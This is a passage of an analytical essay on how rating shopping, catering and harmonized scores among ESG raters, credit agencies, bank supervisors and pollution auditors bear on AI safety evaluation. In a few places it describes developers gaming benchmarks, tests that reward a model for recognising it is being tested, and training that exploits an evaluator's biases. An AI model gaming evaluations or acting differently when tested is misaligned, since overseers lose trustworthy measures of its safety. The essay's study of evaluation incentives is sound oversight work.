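where ζ_j (zeta) is the bias in that evaluator's method. It is positive when the method gives the company more credit than the investment deserves. Nobody observes η itself. But the manager understands the scoring methods well enough to know η + ζ_j, the effect of each unit of investment on the score, before deciding how much to invest.

Some response to that knowledge is desirable, because an investment that raises the score a lot probably does more good than average. Suppose that η averages 1, and that true effects vary from company to company as much as biases do. If one unit of investment would raise a company's score by 3, the best estimate of its true effect is 2, halfway between 3 and the average of 1. A manager motivated only by the score would act as if the effect were 3, and would neglect investments that do a lot of good but barely raise the score.

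Gaming of this kind doesn't require fraud. *The Hidden Risk in ESG Harmonization*, a Smith School of Business essay by one of the model's two authors, gives the example of a company that moves emissions-heavy production to outside suppliers. The company's carbon score improves, but total emissions may not fall. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer that concentrates on whichever safety work its evaluators give too much credit for.

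If the board bases pay on the average of several scores whose biases are independent and equally large, the biases tend to cancel, because some methods overvalue the investment and others undervalue it. In the example above, if the average of four scores would rise by 3 for each unit invested, the best estimate of the true effect is 2.6, compared with 2 for a single score. A manager who acts as if the effect were 3 then overshoots by 0.4 instead of 1. Chaigneau and Sahuguet prove that the distortion disappears as the number of scores grows without limit, and that the board can safely tie more pay to the scores as their number grows. The first few added scores bring most of the benefit if each score is fairly accurate, but the gains come slowly if each is very noisy.

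The board ties the manager's pay to the scores only if it wants more social investment than the stock market rewards. Otherwise, it can get exactly what it wants by tying pay to profits and the share price.

A less prominent result in the same paper may matter more for AI. If the manager doesn't know the evaluator's biases when investing, the board can reach the ideal outcome with a single score, however noisy, because the manager can't tell which investments the evaluator overrates and so can't favor them. This is the economic case for held-out tests. In this model, keeping a test secret helps more than adding evaluators whose methods the developer can study. The benefit lasts only while the test stays secret, and repeated use gradually reveals it.

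More scores don't always help, either. Chaigneau and Sahuguet prove that a second score increases social output if it is precise enough or if its errors have a low enough correlation with the first score's. When neither condition holds, a second score can make the distortion worse. In their numerical example, this happens when the standard deviation of the second score's noise is more than 1.34 times the first's at an error correlation of 0.54, or more than 1.67 times at a correlation of 0.27. They explain that the board can't just ignore a bad score, because investors use it, so it moves the share price on which the manager's pay depends.

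These thresholds depend on one set of assumed values, but the same problem can arise more simply. If the public gives two evaluators equal weight and their errors are independent, the average is less accurate than the first score alone once the second has more than 1.73 times the noise of the first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.54, the threshold falls to 1.27. Journalists who average whatever safety scores they can find run this risk, because nobody publishes the noise levels they would need to decide which scores to discount.

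### Shared errors and shared tricks

Everything in the argument for multiple scores depends on how far evaluators make the same mistakes. Let each of N scores have error variance σ², and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. The average contains N error terms and N(N − 1) pairings between them, so its variance is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If five evaluators have independent errors, each with variance σ², the error in their average score has variance 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², so their average is about as precise as that of 1.7 independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation cannot reduce the variance below 0.5σ², which is the variance for two independent evaluators.

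The correlation between published scores is not a measure of ρ, the correlation between evaluators' errors, because accurate evaluators also agree when they measure the same thing. The average correlation of 0.54 that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon reported between ESG ratings is therefore an upper limit on the correlation between the errors. Chaigneau and Sahuguet point out that if true differences between companies are as large as the noise, two scores with independent errors will still correlate at 0.5. The low correlations between AI safety tests are equally ambiguous, because two tests could produce nearly unrelated rankings and still both reward a model for recognizing that it is being tested.

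This model is too optimistic for AI because its manager can make only a single investment, which moves every score. A developer can also work on one test at a time, by training on problems like those in a particular benchmark. Suppose the developer's reward depends on the average of N scores. Real safety work that raises every score by one point raises the average by one point, while a trick that raises only one score by a point raises the average by 1/N. With five evaluators, the trick is worth using only if it takes less than a fifth as much effort as the real improvement. Adding evaluators therefore helps even though no biases cancel, because it reduces the reward for each trick and leaves the reward for real improvement unchanged.

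Using several evaluators dilutes the gain from a trick only if the trick is specific to one of them. If the benchmarks share an AI judge, a trick that raises that judge's scores earns the full gain, however many benchmarks there are. Developers facing several evaluators therefore have a particular reason to look for weaknesses that the evaluators share.

### One standard or many

Harmonization replaces several metrics with one. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model with independent errors, this reduces gaming only if the single metric is more than N times as precise as each of the N scores it replaces, where precision is one divided by the error variance. If it is less precise than that, managers game more than before. The essay from the Smith School of Business concludes that regulators should consider preserving disagreement among raters, since one official measure gives every executive the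 same clear target.

An official body could pool the budgets of five evaluators and write a test five times as long, but the extra length wouldn't reduce the errors that matter here, which are biases in method that a developer can predict and exploit. Five hundred questions that all reward the same evasive phrasing are no harder to game than a hundred. If the only errors came from asking too few questions, the longer test would be five times as precise as each original, and harmonization would work as well as keeping five separate tests.

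But the condition assumes that evaluators' errors are independent. By the variance formula above, N scores with error correlation ρ are together only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times as precise as one score. For five evaluators with an error correlation of 0.5, a common standard would need to be about 1.7 times as precise as each evaluator, which a well-funded institute might manage. The case against harmonization is therefore strong when evaluators use different methods but weak when they borrow the same questions and judges.

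Harmonizing has other benefits. A single set of rewards avoids the losses that Dixit's formula describes, to the extent that the formula applies. Developers also can't shop among evaluators if there is only one. Chaigneau and Sahuguet leave this out, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that managers could cherry-pick flattering metrics when metrics are diverse.

A single evaluator can also provide some of the benefit of several by being unpredictable. *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009) analyzes principals who keep the reward scheme vague. According to Chaigneau and Sahuguet, in the published version of the model the principal randomly chooses which task will determine the agent's pay, and a cautious agent responds by working on all of them. A harmonized standard with secret weights would apply the same idea, though companies would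 surely object that they couldn't tell what it required.

### When the developer picks the score

These results all change when the audience sees only what the developer chooses to show. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models companies that issue securities, collect ratings from several agencies and disclose only the most favorable one. Every agency is honest and accurate on average, but the published ratings are too high because companies pick the ones that happen to be overestimates.

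Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis because securities had become more complex. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, so this practice alone could not explain the timing. Issuers gain little from shopping for the best rating when agencies agree, as they do about simple assets, but gain more when agencies disagree about complex ones. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce it, but could also cause the market for ratings to collapse.

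The size of the bias is easy to calculate if errors follow a normal distribution. Let a model's true safety be μ. If a developer obtains N scores and publishes the best, the expected published score is

μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × c_N

where c_N is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two evaluators, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because errors that all evaluators share don't help the developer choose among them. For example, suppose that a model deserves a score of 60 and that σ is 10 points. Picking the best of five independent scores gives a published score of about 72 on average. With an error correlation of 0.5, it would be about 68.

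So the divergence that protects an audience that averages the scores misleads an audience that sees only the best one. These are the figures for five equally good evaluators:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Precision one standard needs to replace all five, relative to each | Average inflation if the developer publishes the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2σ² | 5 times | 1.16σ |
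| 0.25 | 0.4σ² | 2.5 times | 1.01σ |
| 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 1.7 times | 0.82σ |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 1.1 times | 0.37σ |
| 1 | σ² | Equal | None |

Customers could correct for this if they knew how many evaluators the developer had tried, but developers have no obvious reason to disclose the number. A customer who knew that a score was the best of five independent ones could subtract 1.16σ. The remaining error would have a variance of about 0.45σ², less than half what it would be if the developer had hired one evaluator and published whatever it found.

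Shopping for the most favorable evaluator also changes how much a developer gains from gaming an evaluation. A trick that raises only one evaluator's score by a point adds 1/N of a point to the average of N evaluators, but it can add a full point to the best score. If the developer needs a good score from every evaluator, the trick helps only if it works on the one that gave the lowest score.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro also model catering, in which agencies can deliberately overstate a rating to win business, at the risk of losing their reputation if the security fails. Some investors discount inflated ratings and others take them at face value. Inflation is worst when many investors are trusting and failures are unlikely to come to light, as in a boom. Competition can make the market less efficient because it gives issuers more agencies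 to shop among. Bolton and his colleagues recommend that issuers pay before learning the rating and that the law require disclosure of every rating an agency produces. The best-of-N calculation depends on issuers choosing which rating to publish, and mandatory disclosure would remove that choice and let the public average the scores. Evidence on credit ratings is needed to tell whether real agencies behaved like those in the models.

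*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how a technology's owner chooses a certifier to persuade people to adopt it. The owner picks the most lenient certifier whose approval would still be persuasive. An obviously attractive technology can use a lenient certifier, while a weaker one needs a stricter certifier. The need to persuade users therefore discourages developers from meeting only the lowest standard when users know which certifiers are strict, but has little effect when they don't. The model also implies that AI developers whose products are already in high demand can most easily rely on a lenient auditor.

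### A worked example

The models above treat safety as a single quantity. When evaluators test different properties, the rule for combining their results also determines which properties a developer works on. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

A model has four safety properties, W, X, Y and Z, and each unit of work on any of them costs the developer 1. Evaluator A passes the model if X is at least 6. Evaluator B requires Y to be at least 4. Evaluator C requires X and Z to be at least 3 each. Nobody tests W. The developer cares only about passing, and looks for the cheapest way to do it:

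| The developer needs | Cheapest choice | W | X | Y | Z | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one pass | B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Any two passes | A and C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All three passes | A, B and C | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |

Requiring a second pass more than doubles the total work but eliminates all work on Y. A and C both test X, so passing both takes 9 units of work instead of the 12 needed to pass them separately. The developer drops B because this pair takes less work than one that includes B. If Y were resistance to helping with bioweapons, the stricter rule would make the model more dangerous. Only a requirement to pass all three protects every tested property.

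No evaluator tests W, so none of the rules gives the developer a reason to work on it. The strictest rule, which requires passing all three evaluators, could even reduce work on W. If the developer can do 13 units of work and would otherwise have put a few into W out of its own concern, passing all three takes all 13. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher problem again, and evaluators can fix it only if one of them starts testing W.

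Suppose next that the developer finds a trick that satisfies B for 1 unit without improving Y. If it needs only one pass, from any evaluator, it uses the trick and does no safety work. If it needs all three, it uses the trick and still does 9 units of real work on X and Z. Requiring a pass from every evaluator therefore limits the damage from one bad test, but the developer can still pass that test without improving Y.

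One unannounced test can replace several announced ones. Suppose an official picks one of the three evaluators at random after the developer has finished the model, and failing costs the developer an amount F. Preparing for all three evaluators costs 13 and removes the risk of failure. Preparing only for B costs 4 and leaves a two-thirds chance of failure, so the expected cost is 4 + 2F/3. Full preparation is the cheapest option once F exceeds 13.5, compared with 13 if the official announces that all three evaluators will be used. One random test is therefore almost as effective here as three announced ones at getting the developer to prepare fully, provided that the penalty is large and the developer can't find out which test is coming.

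### Paying auditors to be vigilant

These examples take the quality of the evaluators for granted. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask what would make auditors of AI companies invest in good testing when the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. In their model, a good auditor earns 1 unit less than a lax one because talent and tools are expensive. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to take safety precautions. The interesting cases are those where skipping precautions is profitable for a company but bad for society, and a good auditor would deter it.

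Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails, although it looks efficient. Companies with a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor earns no bounties and its investment leaves it with a payoff of −1. A lax auditor also catches nobody, but it gets 0 because it didn't invest. Auditors therefore learn not to invest, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor a fixed amount and taking it back if the government discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behavior. A payment of 1.2 raises the good auditor's payoff from −1 to 0.2. The lax auditor's clients are unsafe, so it loses the payment and gets 0. In general, the payment must exceed the difference in cost between good and lax auditing divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that a lax auditor catches an unsafe company. Here, it must exceed 1 if lax auditors catch no unsafe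 companies and 1.33 if they catch half. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, a payment of 1.2 made good auditing common in these cases, though not universal. Adding bounties made the scheme less effective.

Where the risks are low, the scheme can lead vigilant auditors to slow companies down for little benefit, and larger payments make this more common. A more serious problem for frontier AI is that the scheme worked less well with around 10 companies than with 50, and the number of frontier developers is closer to 10. The government must also be able to find out what an auditor missed. It could do that after a data leak or a wave of fraud, but for the dangers that worry people most, it might learn of the failure only from the catastrophe, when taking back a fee would no longer matter.

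In the model, every company must hire an auditor, and the government's payment outweighs the extra profit from being lax. The six companies' agreement with the White House covers hiring auditors, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay them for vigilance. If only the client pays them, the incentives are closer to those in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model.

### How well AI developers fit

Some of these assumptions fit developers closely. Developers know public benchmarks in detail, just as Chaigneau and Sahuguet's manager knows the scoring methods. Safety evaluations often disagree, as ratings of complex securities do in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, so developers can gain a lot by publishing results selectively. But the shopping models apply mainly to the testers developers hire and the benchmarks they choose for their announcements.

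The averaging models fit less well because no board pays a developer according to a weighted average of safety scores, and customers, journalists and officials each form their own view from whatever they happen to see. An average is also the wrong summary for some dangers, since an AI model that reliably refuses to help with fraud but will help with nerve agents may have a respectable average. For such dangers, a model should have to pass every evaluator's test, as in the last row of the worked example, although a single badly designed test can then hold up a safe model.

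Most of the economic models also describe a single decision, while developers release new AI models every few months and see their scores each time. Repetition should make it easier for developers to learn evaluators' biases, which favors gaming. It also gives evaluators a reputation to lose, which discourages them from catering to developers. The economic models don't establish which effect is larger.

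Finally, the agent in all these models is a person or company that understands the metric and responds to it deliberately. AI training can exploit an evaluator's bias even if nobody at the company knows about it. Keeping a test's biases secret from the staff therefore protects the test only if the training process can't find them either, and a process that tries millions of small changes against a score is well suited to doing so. Experiments that train a system against an ensemble of several learned scoring models can test how far the cancellation that Chaigneau and Sahuguet derive for managers also applies to AI training.

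## Credit ratings and bank supervision

Several agencies often rate the same borrower, and researchers can check their ratings against later defaults. A company that wants to borrow from investors issues a bond and usually pays Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade the risk that it won't repay. Grades run from AAA down to D, for default. The most important boundary is between BBB−, the lowest "investment grade" rating, and BB+, the highest "junk" rating, because laws and contracts stop many investors from holding junk.

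Rating agencies once charged the investors who read the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that issuers began paying in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. In 2008, S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate issues, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond, and offered special terms to frequent issuers. A better rating lets the issuer borrow more cheaply, so the agency's paying customers want high ratings.

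Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds have less control over their ratings than this suggests. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay them. They can do this because public companies publish detailed accounts. Since an issuer can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay, there is little room for ratings shopping, and the main worry is catering.

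### A third agency enters

Fitch was a small agency until a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000 turned it into a serious competitor. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch grew more.

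Ratings from the two older agencies rose with Fitch's share. A share 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five, or about one in nine after controlling for each company's finances and permanent characteristics. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating. The link between ratings and yields (the returns investors demand) was also about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high (31%) than in those where it was low (13%).

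The most dramatic result is that companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. These figures don't control for the year or the industry. The published coefficients imply that the default rate fell from about 2.4% to 1.0% for junk-rated companies and rose from 0.3% to 0.5% for investment-grade companies, so most of the change came from the junk-rated group. Inflated ratings alone would raise the default rate of that group, because moving the strongest junk-rated companies up to investment grade leaves weaker ones behind. Less accurate ratings could explain the pattern, but so could a general fall in defaults while Fitch was growing.

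In Becker and Milbourn's better-controlled estimates, the relationship between ratings and default still weakens by almost two-thirds. But this evidence comes from fewer than 200 defaults, and it is only marginally significant when the relationship can vary by year and industry.

They also looked for other explanations. Fitch's growth was unrelated to how much an industry borrowed or how profitable it was. Accounting data predicted defaults about equally well whether Fitch was strong or weak in an industry, so Fitch hadn't simply moved into industries where defaults were hard to predict. Their preferred explanation is that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it brings large future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits.

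Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using the same measure of competition. After controlling for unobserved industry effects, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition didn't inflate them.

Becker and Milbourn tried to address this problem by predicting each industry's later Fitch share from its share in 1995. That works only if an industry's starting share is unrelated to later changes in its ratings for other reasons. If the industries that Fitch had barely entered in 1995 also became safer in ways that companies' accounts don't capture, the method would attribute the resulting rise in ratings to Fitch. The method also produced an estimate 15 times as large as the ordinary one with similar controls, and Becker and Milbourn advise against relying on its size.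 The evidence that competition inflated corporate bond ratings is therefore weak, and any effect is probably modest. The findings on default and yields are harder to dismiss, since ratings can become less informative without rising on average.

A new evaluator may have a different effect when it isn't paid by the companies it rates. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite research by Xia which found that S&P's corporate ratings improved because of competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. But payment can't be the whole explanation, because Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began competing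 with the established agency, A.M. Best.

### The third rating as a tiebreaker

Many issuers buy a rating from Fitch even though Moody's and S&P have already rated the bond. *Tiebreaker*, the main study of this practice, reported in an early version (2008) that 40% to 60% of the bonds in its sample had all three ratings. The extra rating might give investors new information, issuers might seek it because they expect a flattering result, or it might get a bond past a threshold in a regulation or contract. The 2012 version (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann) compared these explanations using differences in ratings, defaults and changes in yields, and found support only for the threshold explanation. Additional ratings didn't seem to provide much more information about credit quality.

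How much a bond issuer gains from a third rating depends on how the ratings are combined. Until July 2005, an influential Lehman Brothers bond index classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond rated BBB− by one and BB+ by the other counted as junk. The index then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. A BBB− from Fitch would now make the same bond investment grade, while a low rating would leave it as junk, so the issuer could ask Fitch for a rating without risking a worse classification.

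Researchers disagree about whether this is shopping. Griffin and colleagues cite *Tiebreaker* as evidence of shopping near the investment-grade boundary, while Becker and Milbourn read an earlier version as evidence against it. As in shopping, the issuer seeks a third rating because it might be favorable, but the two earlier ratings stay public. Either way, the issuer can get a better classification without making the bond any safer.

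### How complex securities got matching ratings

Issuers of complex securities had more freedom to choose. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. The most senior tranche gets paid first and takes losses last, so it can earn an AAA rating even if the loans in the pool are risky. How large it can be depends on how likely the loans are to default, both individually and together.

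Rating agencies couldn't assess a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) from public accounts, so they needed information from the investment bank arranging the deal. The bank could avoid a rating by withholding that information. If it disliked a rating, it could also pay a small fee to cancel the contract and keep the result private. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed CDO ratings at Moody's, told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that he once refused a questionable deal, but the banker brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

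Griffin and colleagues tried to distinguish shopping from catering. If banks only shop among honest agencies, a deal with one AAA rating has probably failed to get a second, so deals with two should perform better. If agencies cater, a second AAA rating means little. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, investors treated the second rating as meaningful, demanding about 0.05 percentage points more yield on deals that only Moody's or only S&P had rated. Even a difference of 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, compared with a typical rating fee of $500,000.

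The investors were wrong, because the odds that a single-rated deal would later breach its terms badly enough to trigger a default notice were roughly a quarter of those for a deal with both ratings, or a little over a third after adjusting for the yields investors had demanded. Ratings shopping alone can't easily explain this. However, only 11% of the deals had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and whether a deal had one rating or two wasn't random. Banks may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals because those were the hardest to sell.

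The stronger evidence comes from 716 deals for which Griffin and colleagues obtained both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. The agencies' estimates differed by an average of 30% for how likely the underlying assets were to default and 57% for how likely they were to default together. When Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6% of the deal's value. Yet in the larger sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, the other did too in 96% of cases by value.

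The agencies closed the gap by making adjustments beyond what their own models supported. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P added about 7 points to its model's figure. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5. Deals with larger upward adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, although staff might have had good reasons for the adjustments, such as a skilled manager running the deal. S&P also downgraded a deal more than Moody's did if S&P had originally considered the collateral riskier, so the initial disagreement contained useful information that investors never saw in the ratings.

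Catering doesn't explain why S&P also adjusted its figures downward when its model was more generous than Moody's, since that would not win it any business. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed deals to fit Moody's model. On average, the final AAA tranche was 6.5 percentage points away from the size that Moody's model implied and 8.4 points away from the size that S&P's implied. This comparison relies on the researchers' reconstruction of Moody's model, because Moody's didn't publish its results. If the researchers are right, the banks were optimizing for Moody's and persuading S&P to go along.

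These results are consistent with those for corporate bonds. Agencies had more to disagree about when they rated a CDO, and its issuer could hide a bad rating, so Skreta and Veldkamp's model would predict more rating inflation for CDOs than for corporate bonds. Griffin and colleagues' evidence suggests that the agencies also relaxed their standards.

### Requiring two ratings

Since 2013, European Union rules have required issuers of structured products to obtain and disclose at least two ratings. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,469 tranches of European securities and compares 1998–2007 with 2014–2018. The share of tranches with matching ratings fell from around 85% during the boom to around 75% after the reforms. Investors also stopped demanding extra yield when ratings matched, which Karimov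 and colleagues interpret as a sign that investors worried less about catering. But tranches with fewer ratings still paid higher yields, which suggests that investors still suspected shopping.

The rule allows some ratings shopping because an issuer can get three ratings and publish the best two. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, this inflates the average published rating by about 0.42 standard deviations, half as much as publishing only the best of the three.

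Yields reflect what investors believe, and before the crisis investors paid extra for second AAA ratings that didn't make a CDO safer. The crisis itself could also have made investors and agencies more careful, as Karimov and colleagues acknowledge. A student thesis, Owlett (2016), provides some evidence that among CDOs issued after the crisis, those with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one, the reverse of the earlier result. The second rating could have become informative again, but the same pattern would appear if agencies were honest and issuers successfully shopped for ratings.

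### Two supervisors for the same bank

Supervisors grade banks too, and American banks have some choice of supervisor. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators became more critical of its property appraisals and of some of the mortgages it sold. If banks under a lenient supervisor fail more often, it's hard to know whether lenient supervision caused the failures or risky banks chose a lenient supervisor.

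Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found a way to separate the two explanations in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Since the mid-1990s, many state-chartered banks have been examined alternately by a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and grade banks on the same scale, called CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

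The schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, so a bank whose loans are going bad can't choose the more lenient one. If one supervisor is consistently harsher, the reason can't be that banks chose their supervisor. Comparing each bank with itself also controls for permanent differences between banks.

Between 1996 and early 2011, the Federal Reserve issued 76% of the downgrades and 43% of the upgrades at the banks it shared with state supervisors. Equally strict supervisors would each have issued about half of both, so the Federal Reserve was stricter than the states on both measures. The FDIC issued 65% of the downgrades and 58% of the upgrades at the banks it shared with the states. This suggests that it was partly more willing to change a grade, although its grades were still harsher on average.

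Banks reported different numbers depending on who supervised them. Under federal supervisors, who were stricter, they reported more overdue loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses. The changes were small in any one quarter. Banks knew when a federal examination was due, and some of the changes began one or two quarters before it. Agarwal and colleagues call this window dressing, though some of it may have been real preparation, since raising capital early does make a bank safer.

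The rotation covers only banks with a grade of 1 or 2 at their last examination, most of them small, so it can't show how supervisors treat large or failing banks. It also can't show which supervisor was right. States with unusually lenient supervisors had more bank failures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between federal and state grades was associated with a failure rate about 40% above average. But lenient supervisors weren't assigned to states at random, and a weak local economy could also cause failures. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that stricter federal supervision reduced new lending.

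Later analysis of the same rotation linked the gap in grades to how much weight supervisors gave local economic conditions and, to a lesser extent, to their resources. It found no support for self-interest as the reason. State supervisors had appeared to be catering to large banks for their fees, because most states charge the banks they supervise, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations, and the 2012 draft found a larger gap for the biggest banks in each state.

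Some disagreement between examiners is also useful. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) predicts supervisory ratings from public data with 70% to 80% accuracy. Examiners with less access to private information, for example because they worked farther from the bank, gave ratings closer to the predictions. At least part of the remaining variation therefore reflects what examiners learned from confidential records. Making every examiner follow a formula based on public data would make ratings more consistent but lose that information.

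### Banks that change supervisors

Banks can't choose their examiners under the rotation, but they can change them by switching between a state charter and a national one. Rezende (2014) studied banks that switched in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*. National banks answer to a different federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), so a switch replaces all the examiners who set the grade.

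Colonial Bank switched to a state charter in 2008 while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) was pursuing a downgrade of its CAMELS grade, which had been 2 in 2007. The bank failed in 2009.

Switching charters was most useful for banks with poor grades. Among national banks with a grade of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better grade at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks with the same grade, about a third of those that stayed and about half of those that switched got a better grade. Switching didn't help the best banks. State banks with a grade of 1 were only half as likely to keep that grade if they moved to a national charter.

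Weak banks that switched supervisors did better whichever way they moved. If one side were simply more lenient, those moving to the stricter side should have done worse. Supervisors may have been favoring new arrivals, but two other explanations involve no favoritism. Supervisors are supposed to turn away unsafe banks, so those that managed to switch may have been the healthiest of the weak ones. Each bank may also have moved to whichever supervisor judged its type of business more favorably.

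To rule these out, Rezende used differences in supervisory fees. The OCC and the states charge different amounts, and their fees jump at certain bank sizes, such as $50 million in assets in New York. These jumps give some banks a reason to switch supervisors that is unrelated to their safety. Using fees calculated only from a bank's size, Rezende estimated that switching raises a bank's chance of a grade of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same grade, which suggests that the new grades were too generous.

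The method assumes that these fee differences affect grades only by causing banks to switch. Bank size might also affect grades in ways that the controls miss, and an effect close to 100% is implausibly large. The direction of the effect is more believable than its magnitude, particularly because the evidence on failures points the same way and doesn't depend on the fees.

### What carries over to AI

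Payment alone doesn't explain these results. Corporate issuers pay for ratings but can't suppress them, and the evidence that those ratings are inflated is weak. CDO issuers could do both, and agencies gave AAA ratings that their own models didn't support. In AI, public benchmark results are the closest equivalent to corporate bond ratings, because developers can't suppress them. Testing before release is more like rating a CDO, because the developer controls access and has a say in what gets published. The CDO evidence is therefore more relevant to contracted testers.

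Frontier models also resemble CDOs in their complexity, which gives competent evaluators room to disagree. CDO ratings show that published agreement can hide such disagreement. If several testers declare a model acceptable, it matters whether their raw results agreed or they settled on the same conclusion afterward. Griffin and colleagues recommend that rating agencies disclose their assumptions and any adjustments beyond their models. AI evaluators could similarly publish their original results alongside their final judgment and explain any difference.

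The biggest difference is whether anyone finds out later that an evaluator was wrong. Defaults and bank failures did reveal errors in credit ratings and bank supervision, but slowly. A company may not have to repay a bond for 10 or 20 years, and the flaws in CDO ratings became obvious only when housing-related loans defaulted together.

Some AI failures are just as visible, such as when users find jailbreaks or attackers hijack agents. But suppose an evaluator concludes that a model can't meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and no attack follows. The evaluator may have been right, or perhaps nobody capable has tried. A careful evaluator and a careless one could therefore have the same record for years, and a developer choosing between them would have little to compare except which one was easier to pass.

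## Accreditation and auditors chosen by the audited

CDO issuers chose and paid their rating agencies, but it's hard to say how much this mattered because there was no similar market in which they couldn't. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes closer to an answer. Researchers and the state's pollution regulator took a group of factories and removed half of them from the usual system of choosing their own auditors, then checked the audits against independent measurements.

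### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification, but the regulator rarely checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

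The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions for two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid each auditor 45,000 rupees per audit regardless of what the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

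Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineering colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks did. The reforms reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

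Plants knew when auditors were coming but not when recheckers were, so part of the gap may have come from plants running their filters harder on audit days. But plants in both groups knew their audit dates, so this can't easily explain the improvement. The reforms also didn't just attract more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that, within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to them than at one that had hired them.

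The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant. But those plants had a record of violations, and their readings were probably real.

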